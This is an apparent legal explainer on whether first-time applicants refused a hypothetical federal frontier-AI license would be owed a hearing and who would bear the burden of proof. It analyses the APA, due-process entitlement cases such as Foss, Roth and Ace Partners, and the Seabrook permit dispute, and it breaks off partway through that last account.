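# Hearing rights and burden of proof for first-time applicants for a frontier AI license

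## Licenses, hearings and proof: the basic law

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, which only a handful of companies can build. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. A license requirement would bar a company from training or releasing such a model without a government agency's permission. As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a license for either step. California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, but these focus mainly on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The proposals in Congress are still bills, including the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service.

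If Congress required a license for frontier AI, the agency would eventually refuse one to some developer. That developer would want to know whether the agency owed it a hearing, and whether it had to prove its model safe or the agency had to prove the model unsafe. Federal agencies already license banks, drugs, dams and pipelines, and the general law on such decisions supplies default answers, which Congress can change within constitutional limits.

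### Who counts as a first-time applicant

A first-time applicant is a person or company that has never held the license it asks for. Three quite different developers fit that description.

One is the newcomer, which has never released a frontier model. A refusal keeps it out of a business it hoped to enter.

Another first-time applicant is the incumbent, whose models were on the market before the license requirement began. It has never held a license because nobody needed one. A refusal could close a business that already has customers, staff and revenue. Congress can let incumbents keep operating while the agency considers their applications, as it did for hazardous waste. The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 required a permit to run a treatment, storage or disposal facility, but facilities that existed in 1980 could keep operating as "interim facilities" until the agency acted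 on their applications. The federal appeals court in Washington described the arrangement in *Chemical Waste Management v. United States* (1989), a case in Open Casebook's *Adjudication*. If an AI statute had no such clause, the incumbent would have to stop operating on the effective date or break the law.

The remaining applicant is a licensed developer seeking approval for a new model under a statute that licenses each model separately. The company has dealt with the agency before, but its existing license doesn't cover the new model. A refusal blocks only that model and leaves the company's older products on sale. Much would depend on how the statute defines when an update becomes a new model, since developers update their models often.

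All three might fill in the same form, but they stand to lose different things, and what an applicant already has matters a great deal in the law on hearings.

### Three sources of a hearing right

A refused applicant can look for a right to a hearing in the licensing statute itself, in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which is the general statute on how federal agencies decide, and in the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment. (The Fourteenth Amendment contains a matching clause for the states.)

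An applicant's right to a trial-type hearing under the APA depends on the licensing statute. Section 554 of the APA applies only where a statute requires the agency to offer a hearing and decide the case "on the record" of it. If Congress puts "on the record" into the licensing statute, the APA supplies the rest of the procedure. If Congress requires only a "hearing", the parties will probably argue about what it meant. If the statute does not require a hearing, the APA guarantees the applicant rather little. The agency must deal with the application within a reasonable time, let the applicant appear with a lawyer, and give prompt notice of a denial with a brief statement of the grounds.

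Courts may not demand procedures beyond those in the APA, other relevant statutes and the Constitution, even if judges think a fuller hearing would be fairer (Harrington and Sheffner 2021, *Informal Administrative Adjudication*, a primer for Congress). An agency may choose to offer more, but it must follow any extra procedures it writes into its regulations (Asimow 2023, *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*).

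The Due Process Clause sets the minimum procedure, which Congress and the agency can exceed. An applicant with a statutory right to a hearing on the record will therefore seldom need to rely on the Constitution, while one whose statute provides only for a decision on the papers may have nothing else to rely on.

### Why a refusal is an "adjudication"

The APA sorts most binding agency decisions into rules and orders, and a license refusal is an order. Section 551, in the National Archives' text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, defines a "license" to include any "agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". If a bill required a "clearance" or "authorization" before release, the APA would therefore treat it as a license, whatever the bill called it. "Licensing" includes the process of granting, renewing, denying,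 revoking or conditioning a license. An "order" is an agency's final disposition, "affirmative" or "negative", of any matter "other than rule making but including licensing". "Adjudication" is the process of arriving at an order.

The *Administrative Procedure Act* already contained the words "but including licensing" when Congress passed it in 1946. They matter because the APA defines a rule broadly enough to include agency statements of "particular applicability and future effect", which would arguably cover permission for one company to release one model in the future. Asimow calls the definitions defective for this reason, and notes that, read literally, they would make even an order telling a single company to stop an unlawful practice a rule. The express mention of licensing makes clear that a licensing decision is an order, even where it affects the public at large, as with a new drug,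 a dam or a power plant. A frontier model would be a similar case.

The distinction between rules and orders matters because due process does not entitle people to individual hearings on general rules. Two Supreme Court cases from Denver illustrate this. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had assessed a tax on the residents of one district without letting them speak, and the Court found a denial of due process. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), state boards had raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city, and the Court held that no hearing was necessary. According to Harrington and Sheffner, the Court distinguished the earlier case because it concerned a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

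An AI agency could use this distinction to narrow its hearings by settling more questions by general rule. Suppose it adopts a rule against releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer could comment on the draft rule and challenge the final version in court, but due process would not give that developer its own hearing on whether the rule is wise. Any right to a hearing would come later and would cover whether the developer's model gives that kind of help.

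### Formal and informal adjudication

Formal adjudication under sections 554, 556 and 557 of the APA resembles a trial without a jury. The agency gives notice of the issues, and the parties present evidence, rebut opposing evidence and cross-examine witnesses as far as full disclosure of the facts requires. An administrative law judge, an agency official with unusual protection against dismissal, normally presides. The decision must rest on the hearing record alone and contain findings and conclusions. The APA relaxes some of these rules for an "initial license", meaning a license the applicant has not held before. For instance, the section 554 rule that keeps an agency's investigators out of its decisions does not apply to initial license applications.

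Informal adjudication is any agency adjudication that the APA's formal provisions do not govern. Some experts estimate that it makes up as much as 90% of all agency adjudication, according to Harrington and Sheffner. It can still resemble a trial. Immigration courts, for example, hear witnesses and allow cross-examination. Asimow therefore separates informal proceedings in which some other law requires an evidentiary hearing from those in which no law does. New drug approvals and national bank charters are in the second group, so high stakes alone have not led Congress to require such a hearing. An applicant for a bank charter may get to meet with officials and file more material, but it has no right to a neutral judge or to a decision based only on the record.

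Bremer (2022), in *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication*, offers a rival account, arguing from the research behind the APA that its drafters meant informal and formal procedure as successive stages of one process. On their view, inspections, examinations and conferences would resolve nearly every case, and a statutory hearing requirement would move the few remaining disputes to a formal hearing. Section 554(c) offers some support, since it has the agency consider facts, arguments and settlement offers before it holds a hearing on whatever the parties cannot resolve. On either account, a right to a formal hearing on a model license would not mean a trial for every model. Agency staff would review the developer's tests first, and the hearing would matter to an applicant that still disagreed with the staff.

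### The two steps of due process

Where the statutes give no hearing, the applicant must rely on the Constitution. Courts analyze a due process claim in two steps, which the Supreme Court restated in *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), a parole case. They first ask whether the government has deprived a person of a liberty or property interest. If it has, they ask whether the procedures were sufficient.

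Many due process claims fail at the first step, which is to identify a protected interest. The Fifth Amendment protects "life, liberty, or property". Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), as Harrington and Sheffner summarize it, a person has a property interest in a benefit only with a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and that claim has to come from a source outside the Constitution, such as a statute. A hope or a one-sided expectation is not enough. Liberty is broader and includes the freedom to take up a common occupation. A license that someone already holds can be property, but a first-time applicant has a harder argument because it has never held the license. If it cannot identify a protected interest, the Due Process Clause requires no procedure at all, however much money the refusal costs.

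An applicant with a protected interest still has to show what process is due. Notice and some opportunity to be heard are generally the minimum. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide whether more is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of error and the government's interest. The required process is often much less than a trial. It may be an exchange of documents, and it may come after the government has acted.

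### Who has to prove what

The value of a hearing depends on who must prove the disputed point. Lawyers use "burden of proof" loosely for two separate duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for an issue to be considered. A developer who has that burden and files no test results loses before the evidence is weighed. The party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. The usual civil standard is "preponderance of the evidence", meaning more likely than not, and "clear and convincing evidence" is more demanding.

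For formal hearings, section 556(d) of the APA places the "burden of proof" on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise. The leading case on those words is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). It concerned the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule, under which a person claiming disability benefits won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Under that rule, a coal miner and the widow of an injured worker had each been awarded benefits. The Supreme Court rejected the rule by six votes to three. It reasoned that when Congress passed the APA in 1946, lawyers understood "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion, so a claimant must lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

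A company that asks for a license is the proponent of the order granting it, so under section 556(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) it bears the burden of proof and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Section 556(d) does not itself apply outside formal hearings, but the ordinary rule supports the same result. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a dispute over a child's special education, the Supreme Court placed the burden of persuasion on the party seeking relief because Congress had not assigned it to anyone. The APA defines "relief" to include the grant of a license.

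Congress could place the burden of proof on the agency instead of the applicant by choosing a different design. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give the government power to stop unsafe models. If developers could release their models unless an agency issued a blocking order, the agency would be the proponent of that order, and evenly balanced evidence would favor the developer.

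The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981) that the standard of proof in formal APA hearings is preponderance of the evidence unless Congress sets another standard, subject to constitutional limits. It applied that standard even though the sanction was severe, a permanent bar from associating with any investment adviser. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the Court unanimously called preponderance the default in civil litigation and listed three main grounds for a stricter standard: a statute requires it, the Constitution requires it, or the government is taking unusually coercive action, such as stripping a person of citizenship. Refusing a commercial license does not much resemble such coercive action. The constitutional ground is harder to dismiss, because the Court's examples include First Amendment cases and a developer may argue that releasing a model is speech.

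Suppose a regulator has read all the evidence and thinks a model is 50% likely to be safe, as the statute defines "safe". Further tests then raise the figure to 60%. Courts attach no fixed percentage to "clear and convincing", so this example uses 75%.

| Who must prove what | Standard | Winner at 50% safe | Winner at 60% safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant must prove the model safe | Preponderance (over 50%) | Agency | Applicant |
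| Applicant must prove the model safe | Clear and convincing (75%) | Agency | Agency |
| Agency must prove the model unsafe | Preponderance (over 50%) | Applicant | Applicant |
| Agency must prove the model unsafe | Clear and convincing (75%) | Applicant | Applicant |

Under the preponderance standard, shifting the burden of proof changes the result only at an exact tie. If the regulator thinks a model is 60% likely to be safe, and so 40% likely to be unsafe, the applicant wins whoever has the burden. The burden matters far more under a higher standard. With a 75% threshold, an applicant that must prove safety loses if the probability of safety is below 75%, but if the agency must prove danger, the applicant wins whenever that probability is above 25%. Between those two figures, the burden decides the outcome. Shifting the burden alone may therefore matter less than it seems, unless the standard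 of proof also rises.

The percentages measure how sure the regulator must be that a model is safe. How safe the model has to be is a separate choice, and it may matter more. A statute could define a safe model as one with less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a mass-casualty event, and require the applicant to prove that by a preponderance of the evidence. Proving it would be very hard, even under this ordinary standard of proof.

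The burden of production can also help an applicant. According to a House committee report on the APA, which the Court quoted in *Steadman*, a party with the burden who presents a substantial case will prevail unless the other side discredits or rebuts it. In a formal hearing, then, an agency could not reject a developer's thorough safety tests because of unexplained doubts. It would have to find fault with the tests or present evidence of its own.

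Only the agency does this weighing. A court reviewing a formal decision asks only whether a reasonable mind could accept the evidence as adequate, so on a record as close as 50% or 60%, it could well uphold either a grant or a refusal. But putting the burden of proof on the wrong party is a mistake of law, which a court will correct. The claimants in *Greenwich Collieries* had won before the agency but lost their awards because the agency had made this mistake.

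## Fishing permits and admission to the bar: when a first-time applicant has a protected interest

A developer refused its first license has a due process claim only if it has a property or liberty interest at stake. The federal appeals courts have mostly dealt with this question in disputes over everyday permits, for businesses such as casinos, restaurants and scooter rentals, and the applicants usually lose. An exception is the Ninth Circuit's *Foss v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (1998), in which a fisherman established a property interest in a permit he had never held. (The country has twelve regional appeals courts, called circuits, which can differ on a point of law until the Supreme Court settles it. The Ninth Circuit covers Alaska and the West Coast, among other places.)

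### A late application for a fishing permit

Entry to the halibut and sablefish fisheries off Alaska was once unlimited. In 1993 the Secretary of Commerce adopted a quota program to prevent overfishing. The National Marine Fisheries Service would divide the allowable catch among people who had landed either fish in certain past years, using a formula to calculate each share. From then on, nobody could fish there commercially without a quota permit. The agency would make the initial division only once and accepted applications from January 17 to July 15, 1994.

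Richard Foss had fished off Alaska for years before he left to fish for tuna in the South Pacific in 1988. The agency mailed two applications to the last address it had for him, a house where he had lived with his then-wife, but he received neither. His application arrived 45 days late, and the agency rejected it. Both sides agreed that the permit would have been worth about $850,000.

The trial court held that Foss had no property interest in a permit he had not yet received. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the agency had no discretion to turn him down if he qualified. Under the agency's regulations, the regional administrator "shall" assign quota to every qualified person with legal landings in the right years. The criteria were who had owned or leased the vessel and how much fish it had landed, both matters of record. The court had reasoned the same way about an applicant for welfare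 in *Griffeth v. Detrich* (1979), and about companies that wanted licenses for amusement games in Phoenix, where the city code had no open-ended factors for officials to weigh.

The court also noted that a quota permit can be sold, leased, inherited and divided in a divorce. That makes a permit property once somebody has it, but it doesn't explain why an applicant has a claim to one. The court's holding therefore depends on the mandatory criteria, which were in the agency's regulations. The general fisheries statute behind those regulations gave nobody an entitlement, and the court distinguished an earlier case on that ground. An agency can therefore create a property interest through its own rules, even if Congress did not create one.

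*Foss* helps some AI applicants more than others. Foss had never held a quota permit, but his claim to one was based on fish he had already caught. A newcomer with no past landings would not have qualified. The AI developer most like him is one whose models were on sale before the license requirement began.

Foss still lost. He argued that the agency could not cut off his right to a permit unless he actually knew of the deadline. The Ninth Circuit found the agency's efforts more than adequate. The agency had published the deadline in the Federal Register, sent applications to more than 12,000 people, bought advertisements and held workshops in Alaska and Washington. It had scheduled part of the application period for months when much of the fleet was idle. By Foss's own estimate, only five applicants had claimed they received no actual notice. After the refusal, he appealed within the agency,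 where an appeals officer reviewed his extensive submission and wrote a careful decision.

His property interest thus entitled him to reasonable notice and a fair chance to present his case, and the agency had already provided both. The few companies able to build a frontier model are very unlikely to miss a licensing deadline, so the internal appeal is the more useful part of *Foss* for them. Whether an AI developer could demand more than that depends on the *Mathews v. Eldridge* balancing test.

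### Entitlement in the Supreme Court

The entitlement test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Regents v. Roth*. A Wisconsin state university declined to rehire David Roth, a teacher whose one-year contract ended in June 1969, and gave no reasons. The lower courts weighed his interest in the job against the university's interest in acting quickly, and ordered the university to give him reasons and a hearing. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that at the first step of a due process claim, a court looks to the nature of the interest, not its weight. An AI developer therefore cannot establish a property interest just by showing that it would lose billions of dollars.

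Roth's claim failed because he had no property interest in being rehired, even if most teachers in his position were. His contract had ended, and neither it nor any state law or university policy entitled him to another year's work.

The opinion supports both sides of an argument about first-time applicants. An agency would quote the Court's statement that property protection covers interests "that a person has already acquired". An applicant would answer with the Court's account of *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which people facing the loss of welfare payments won a right to a hearing. The Court noted that they had not yet shown they were eligible and could use the hearing to try. The applicant's reading is more logical, since a hearing on eligibility would be useless if only people who had already proved their eligibility could have one. But the families in *Goldberg* were receiving payments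 when the dispute began, so the case does not settle what an applicant is owed.

In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether first-time applicants have a protected interest. Congress had offered emergency loans at one percent interest to farmers in northern Florida who had lost crops in a flood. Some missed the April 1974 deadline and sued, arguing that the government's press releases had not described the generous terms. The Court said it had "never held that applicants for benefits, as distinct from those already receiving them", have an entitlement that due process protects. It then assumed for the sake of argument that they do, and found the notice "more than ample".

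The remark in *Lyng* is therefore not a ruling that applicants have no property interest. It does confirm that as of 1986 no Supreme Court decision had recognized one for applicants seeking benefits, and government lawyers can fairly cite it for that. Twelve years later, the Ninth Circuit in *Foss* cited *Lyng* on the adequacy of notice but did not discuss the remark, which would not have changed the outcome because Foss would have lost anyway.

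### How discretion defeats a claim

In *Jacobson v. Hannifin* (1980), eighteen years before *Foss*, the Ninth Circuit applied the same test to a casino license and reached the opposite result. A man had held a license to run a Nevada casino until the business went bankrupt and the license expired. He then applied for a license as the building's landlord and sued for $7 million over the state's handling of his application. The court treated him as a first-time applicant. Nevada's gaming commission had "full and absolute power and authority to deny any application" for any cause it considered reasonable, and the court held that this discretion ruled out a property interest.

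Jacobson also argued that the gaming statute gave him a property interest because it required the commission to explain a denial in writing. The Ninth Circuit rejected this too, because procedural rules ordinarily don't create a property interest unless they are meant to limit the agency's grounds for refusal. Congress could therefore give AI applicants written reasons and a meeting with officials without giving them an entitlement to a license.

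The Ninth Circuit's *Kraft v. Jacka* (1989) extended this reasoning to businesses that were already operating. Nevada regulators had doubts about a group of slot machine companies, so they gave them one-year trial licenses. When the year ended, the commission voted four to one against further licenses. The companies argued that this amounted to revoking licenses they held. The court found that a company whose limited license had expired was in the same position as a first-time applicant. Renewal of a permanent Nevada license, by contrast, was virtually automatic once the holder paid its fees and taxes. An AI agency that was unsure about a developer might well want to issue a trial license, and under *Kraft* the developer would have no property interest in a second one.

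The companies in *Kraft* said they had invested hundreds of thousands of dollars because officials had assured them of further licenses. The only evidence was one board member's comment that the board "may very well entertain" a full license if no material problems emerged, and the court did not regard that comment as a promise.

A recent decision on scooter permits may matter more to a federal AI license because it comes from the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. In *Pheenix USH LLC v. District Department of Transportation* (2025), the scooter company Spin had held city permits from 2019 through 2024. For the 2025–26 cycle, the city scored the applications, gave the permits to higher-scoring companies, and ordered Spin off the streets. The court held that Spin was unlikely to succeed on its due process claim because city law allowed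 the transportation director to issue no permits at all, and nobody has a property interest in something the government may decline to award to anyone. Spin's earlier permits did not help its claim because they gave it no right of renewal. Congress could produce the same result for AI by capping the number of licenses and letting the agency decide whether to issue any.

In *Caesars Mass. Dev. Co., LLC v. Crosby* (2015), a casino licensing case, the First Circuit based its reasoning partly on the danger of the activity. A racetrack company had applied for a Massachusetts casino license, with Caesars as the proposed operator. Caesars withdrew at the racetrack's request after a state report found it unsuitable. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Caesars Massachusetts Management Co., LLC v. Crosby*, the statute gave the gaming commission full discretion over applications and gave applicants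 no right to have a refusal reviewed. The First Circuit held that Caesars had no protected property interest. It also rejected a claim of unequal treatment, because state law called for "highly discretionary judgment" about an activity with "substantial risks of commercial and social harm". Congress could easily describe frontier AI in those terms.

The most detailed account of how much agency discretion defeats a property interest is in the Second Circuit's *Ace Partners, LLC v. Town of East Hartford* (2018). In that court, whose region includes New York, an applicant has a property interest only if the agency's discretion is so narrow that approval of a proper application is "virtually assured". Ace, a pawnshop in Connecticut, also dealt in precious metals, which required a separate license. After police arrested two employees for trying to buy stolen goods, the police chief declined to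 renew Ace's licenses and refused to meet with the company. A trial court found that Ace had been entitled to notice and a hearing on the precious metals license, and awarded it $352,660 in damages plus interest and attorney's fees.

The Second Circuit reversed that award. Ace had argued that because the statute said the police chief "shall refuse" a license to a convicted felon, he had to license anyone who was not a felon. The court answered that this clause limited the chief's power to grant licenses, not his power to deny them. The statute also let the chief set "any requirements for licensure" at any time before he issued a license, so no applicant could be sure of meeting them. A licensing statute can therefore contain mandatory language without giving applicants an entitlement.

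### Whether the courts disagree

These results differ mostly because the licensing laws differ. The Ninth Circuit found a property interest in a fishing permit but not in a casino license because fisheries officials had to grant the permit to anyone who qualified, while the gaming commission could refuse a license for any reasonable cause. The scooter and precious metals cases fit the same pattern. Foss would probably also have met the Second Circuit's "virtually assured" test, since the agency only had to check his records and apply a formula.

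Two other circuits have used broader language, under which even Foss might have failed. In the Sixth Circuit's *Clair v. Northern Kentucky Independent Health District* (2007), a family business wanted a food service permit. The court agreed with the trial judge on two grounds. The first was the usual one, that the health district had considerable discretion. The second was an analogy to earlier decisions that "first-time applicants for liquor or entertainment licenses" have no protected property interest. This second ground depends on who is applying, regardless of what the permit law requires of the agency.

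The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, went at least as far in September 2025, when it ruled against Sonia Hernandez Caruso (Fifth Circuit, 2025). Caruso, an osteopathic physician representing herself, had challenged the Texas Medical Board's refusal to give her a full medical license. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Doctor Fails to Revive Claims Over Medical License Denial* (2025), the court reasoned that practicing medicine in Texas is a privilege and not a right, and that she had no property interest in a license she had not acquired. Calling it a privilege is hard to reconcile with *Roth*, in which the Supreme Court said it had "fully and finally rejected" the distinction between rights and privileges in due process cases.

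This split has limited significance. *Clair* and the Caruso decision are both unpublished, meaning that the courts did not intend them as precedent, and the court in *Clair* could also rely on official discretion to reach its result. The Sixth Circuit took a more careful approach in May 2026 in another unpublished case, *Naturale & Co. v. Eck*. A company wanted to open a marijuana shop in Hamtramck, Michigan, just before the city banned new ones, and said the city clerk had promised to exempt it. The court examined Michigan law rather than disposing of the claim on the ground that first-time applicants never have a property interest. It found that the clerk, whose duties included elections, council minutes and pet licenses, had no power to waive a city ordinance.

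The courts seem to disagree on whether a first-time applicant can ever have a property interest, but few cases have depended on the answer. *Foss* is more persuasive. Under *Roth*, a property interest depends on what existing law promises, and a law can promise a license to people who do not hold one yet. But the Supreme Court's remark in *Lyng* leaves room for the opposite answer, and the Court might have to decide the question if a developer is refused a license under a mandatory AI statute.

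### Two ways to write an AI license clause

Suppose Congress is choosing between two clauses for a frontier AI statute. Under the first, the agency "shall issue" a license if the applicant shows A, B and C:

- A: an accredited laboratory has run the required safety tests on the model.
- B: the model's scores on those tests are below the danger limits set by regulation.
- C: the developer stores the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, in a facility certified to a named security standard.

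Under the second clause, the agency "may issue" a license if it finds that doing so is in the public interest.

A first-time applicant submits test results and a security certificate. The agency denies the license because it believes the laboratory used an outdated version of one test. The laboratory says it used the current version.

Under the "shall issue" clause, the newcomer has a good claim to a property interest, because the agency must grant the license if the newcomer is right about the disputed fact. In the Ninth Circuit, *Foss* would support a right to learn the agency's reason and answer it. The Second Circuit would probably agree, but the agency could cite *Clair* in the Sixth Circuit and the Caruso decision in the Fifth. Several leading developers are based in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so they could probably rely on *Foss* unless Congress sent all licensing disputes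 to another court.

The newcomer has no property interest under the "may issue" clause, even if it is right about the test. The agency could accept the laboratory's account and still refuse the license, for instance because it thinks another frontier developer would speed up a dangerous race. The newcomer would still get the prompt notice and brief statement of grounds that the APA requires, and a court could set aside an arbitrary refusal. But the newcomer would have no property-based constitutional right to answer the agency before the decision.

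Real statutes tend to fall between these two clauses. Congress might replace A, B and C with a single condition, that the model be "reasonably safe". The agency would still have to license every model that met the condition, but deciding whether a model met it would take much judgment. The Second Circuit noted in *Ace Partners* that Connecticut courts treat a similar phrase, "suitable person", as a grant of discretion. A developer could counter with *Greenholtz v. Nebraska Penal Inmates* (1979), in which the Supreme Court recognized a due process interest for prisoners seeking parole under a statute providing that the board "shall" release them unless certain conditions applied. Like the licensing agency, a parole board has to predict danger. But *Greenholtz* concerned liberty, not property, and a court could confine it to prisoners.

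| Wording of the AI statute | Property interest for a first-time applicant? | Closest decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall issue" if the applicant shows A, B and C | Yes in the Ninth Circuit, probably in the Second | *Foss* |
| "Shall issue" if the model is reasonably safe | Uncertain | *Foss* for the applicant, *Ace Partners* for the agency |
| "Shall issue" if the applicant meets A, B, C and anything else the agency requires before issuance | Probably not | *Ace Partners* |
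| "Shall refuse" if the model fails a test, with no duty to license models that pass | No | *Ace Partners* |
| "May issue" up to five licenses to the applicants with the highest scores | No | *Pheenix* |
| "May issue" if in the public interest | No | *Jacobson* |

The agency's regulations could change some of these answers. Under a "may issue" clause, the agency might adopt a rule that it will license any developer that shows A, B and C. Developers could then argue, as in *Foss*, that the rule gave them an entitlement that the statute did not. The agency would reply that the city in Spin's case also had detailed scoring rules, and that they created no property interest because the director could still refuse everyone. A cautious agency would state in its rule that it keeps the power to refuse every applicant.

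### Lawyers, scooter companies and the liberty to work

An applicant without a property interest may still have a liberty interest in taking up a common occupation, which doesn't require a statutory entitlement. The most useful cases for a first-time applicant involve people who wanted to practice before a court or tribunal and had never been admitted.

In *Goldsmith v. Board of Tax Appeals* (1926), a federal board rejected a man's application to practice before it and gave him neither a hearing nor a statement of reasons. The board's rules made certain lawyers and accountants eligible but let it deny admission "in its discretion". Chief Justice Taft wrote that the board could use this discretion only after a fair investigation, with notice, a hearing and an opportunity to answer. These comments on due process were not essential to the result, because the Supreme Court decided the case on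 other grounds.

*Roth* discusses *Goldsmith* in its section on property, as a case in which eligibility rules gave an applicant an interest that due process protected. *Goldsmith* is a difficulty for the circuits that hold that discretion defeats such an interest, because the board's rules expressly reserved discretion. An AI developer refused a license should cite it. The agency would answer that the relevant passage in *Goldsmith* is nearly a century old, was not necessary to the decision, and concerned an individual's fitness for a profession.

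The bar admission cases give first-time applicants stronger support. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), New Mexico had refused to let a man take its bar examination because of doubts about his character, and the Supreme Court held that the refusal violated due process. Schware had received a hearing, but the evidence against him was too weak to justify the refusal. In *Willner v. Committee on Character* (1963), New York had rejected an applicant on character grounds, and the Court held that he was entitled to a hearing at which he could confront the charges. (The Court addressed the separate question of who has to prove good character in *Konigsberg v. State Bar* in 1961.) Neither man had been admitted to the bar that rejected him, but the lack of an existing license did not defeat either claim.

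An AI company would have to show that this protection extends to businesses. *Roth* describes liberty as belonging to individuals, and some of its examples, such as marrying and bringing up children, make no sense for a corporation. Even so, the appeals courts have considered companies' liberty claims on their merits. In *Pheenix*, the D.C. Circuit accepted that "debarment", meaning exclusion from a line of work, would affect a protected liberty interest, but it rejected Spin's claim because the city had refused only one permit and had invited the company to apply again. In *Kraft*, two companies complained that Nevada's gaming board had called them unsuitable without notice. The Ninth Circuit found no liberty interest because the companies had not shown that the comment would hurt any of their later applications.

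A company's liberty claim therefore depends mainly on how much of its business the refusal shuts down. A developer refused permission for one model could keep selling its older models and submit a revised version. The Supreme Court rejected David Roth's liberty claim because he had lost one job and remained free to look for another, and the same reasoning would apply to this developer. A permanent order against training any frontier model would resemble debarment and would give the developer a much stronger claim.

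The harder case is a newcomer that is refused its first company-wide license but may reapply. Spin could look for permits in other cities, but if federal law required a license for every frontier model, a refused developer could not build one anywhere in the United States. Permission to reapply in two years would also help an AI developer less than a scooter company, because competitors could release several generations of models in the meantime. The agency would reply that the company can still build smaller models or sell products based on other companies' models, so the refusal closes one line of business and leaves the occupation open. Under the existing cases, the agency would probably win. A court that took the bar admission cases seriously might decide otherwise if the refusal rested on the character of the company's founders.

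A refusal that damages someone's reputation can raise a further liberty claim. *Roth* requires notice and a chance to respond when the government puts a person's "good name, reputation, honor, or integrity" at stake. In *Kraft*, the Ninth Circuit limited this to charges of "moral turpitude", meaning serious wrongdoing, that also deprive the person of other opportunities. Nevada had notified every gaming licensee in the state by letter that Kraft's application had failed, but the letter gave no reasons, and the court held that readers' inferences were not enough. But if an AI agency published a finding that a chief executive had faked safety tests, the executive could demand a hearing to clear their name, although winning would not oblige the agency to grant the license.

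### When an entitlement would begin

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, apply some of this law to AI. Alex Mark is a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They favor laws requiring developers to get government approval before training or releasing powerful models. In their summary, they call the due process concerns about such laws "negligible", but advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

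The paper argues that courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that does not exist yet, but that money spent on design before training could create an expectation of entitlement. It therefore suggests applying certification standards from the earliest stage, when a model is still an idea. It also suggests that licenses should lapse unless the holder renews them in time, so that no developer acquires an indefinite entitlement.

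The cases on applicants support part of this. Mark and Scher are right that Congress can largely control whether an entitlement exists, because under *Roth* the entitlement comes from the law Congress writes. Expiry dates also work as they expect, at least where the law promises no renewal. In *Kraft*, *Ace Partners* and *Pheenix*, businesses whose licenses had expired all lost their cases. But the Second Circuit noted in *Ace Partners* that Illinois law treats a refusal to renew for cause like a revocation, which gives the holder a property interest in renewal.

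Their worry about money already spent seems overstated. The slot machine companies in *Kraft* had invested heavily, as had the Hamtramck marijuana company, which had leased a shop and begun rebuilding it. The city's business license form had warned that anyone who spent money before receiving every approval did so at their own risk. Neither court found that the spending created a property interest. To claim one, a developer would need a clear promise from an official with the power to make it, and an AI agency could guard against such claims by printing a similar warning on its application form.

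Timing also matters less than Mark and Scher suggest. They do not discuss *Foss* or *Lyng*, the two decisions most relevant to people who have never held the benefit they want. Foss had a property interest in a quota permit that did not exist when he applied for it, because the agency had to issue it to anyone who qualified. An AI statute with mandatory criteria could likewise give a developer an interest in a license for an untrained model, if the criteria concerned only the developer's plans and security. If regulators followed the advice to define when an entitlement begins, for example by declaring that it begins once the applicant has shown A, B and C, they would create the interest that a "may issue" clause avoids.

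Congress may not be free to choose the "may issue" clause. If courts treat the release of a model as speech, the First Amendment limits how much discretion a licensing official can have. Mark and Scher recommend that an approval law then contain clear standards for granting and denying a license. Foss's property interest also came from clear standards that bound the agency. A statute written to survive a free speech challenge could therefore also give first-time applicants a due process claim, and the due process concern would no longer be negligible.

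## The Seabrook discharge permit: when a statute requires a formal hearing

A developer refused a license would look to the licensing statute before the Constitution. If Congress has ordered a hearing on license applications, the developer can demand one without proving a property or liberty interest. Section 554 of the APA makes that hearing a formal, trial-type one when the statute requires the agency to decide "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing". Congress often writes only "hearing" or "public hearing", and courts have disagreed for about fifty years over whether those words are enough to require a formal hearing. Much of the disagreement goes back to the discharge permit for the Seabrook nuclear power plant in New Hampshire.

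### Warm water at Seabrook

The Public Service Company of New Hampshire wanted to cool its planned plant at Seabrook with seawater. The plant would take in water from the Gulf of Maine and discharge it 39°F warmer. Occasionally, it would also send 120°F water out through the intake tunnel to kill the organisms living there. Heat is a pollutant under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act of 1972, now better known as the Clean Water Act, so the company needed a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its design did not meet EPA's standards. The Act allowed an exemption if, "after opportunity for public hearing", an applicant showed that the standards were stricter than necessary to protect the local fish, shellfish and wildlife. The company applied for a permit and an exemption in August 1974.

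EPA's regional administrator approved the cooling system in 1975. The agency then held a trial-type hearing in the spring of 1976 at the request of environmental groups, after which the regional administrator reversed his decision. The company appealed to the head of EPA, who asked six agency advisers to review the file. They thought the company had proved its case on everything except the 120°F flushing. The head of EPA asked the company for more information on that point, turned down the groups' request for a further hearing, and granted the exemption.

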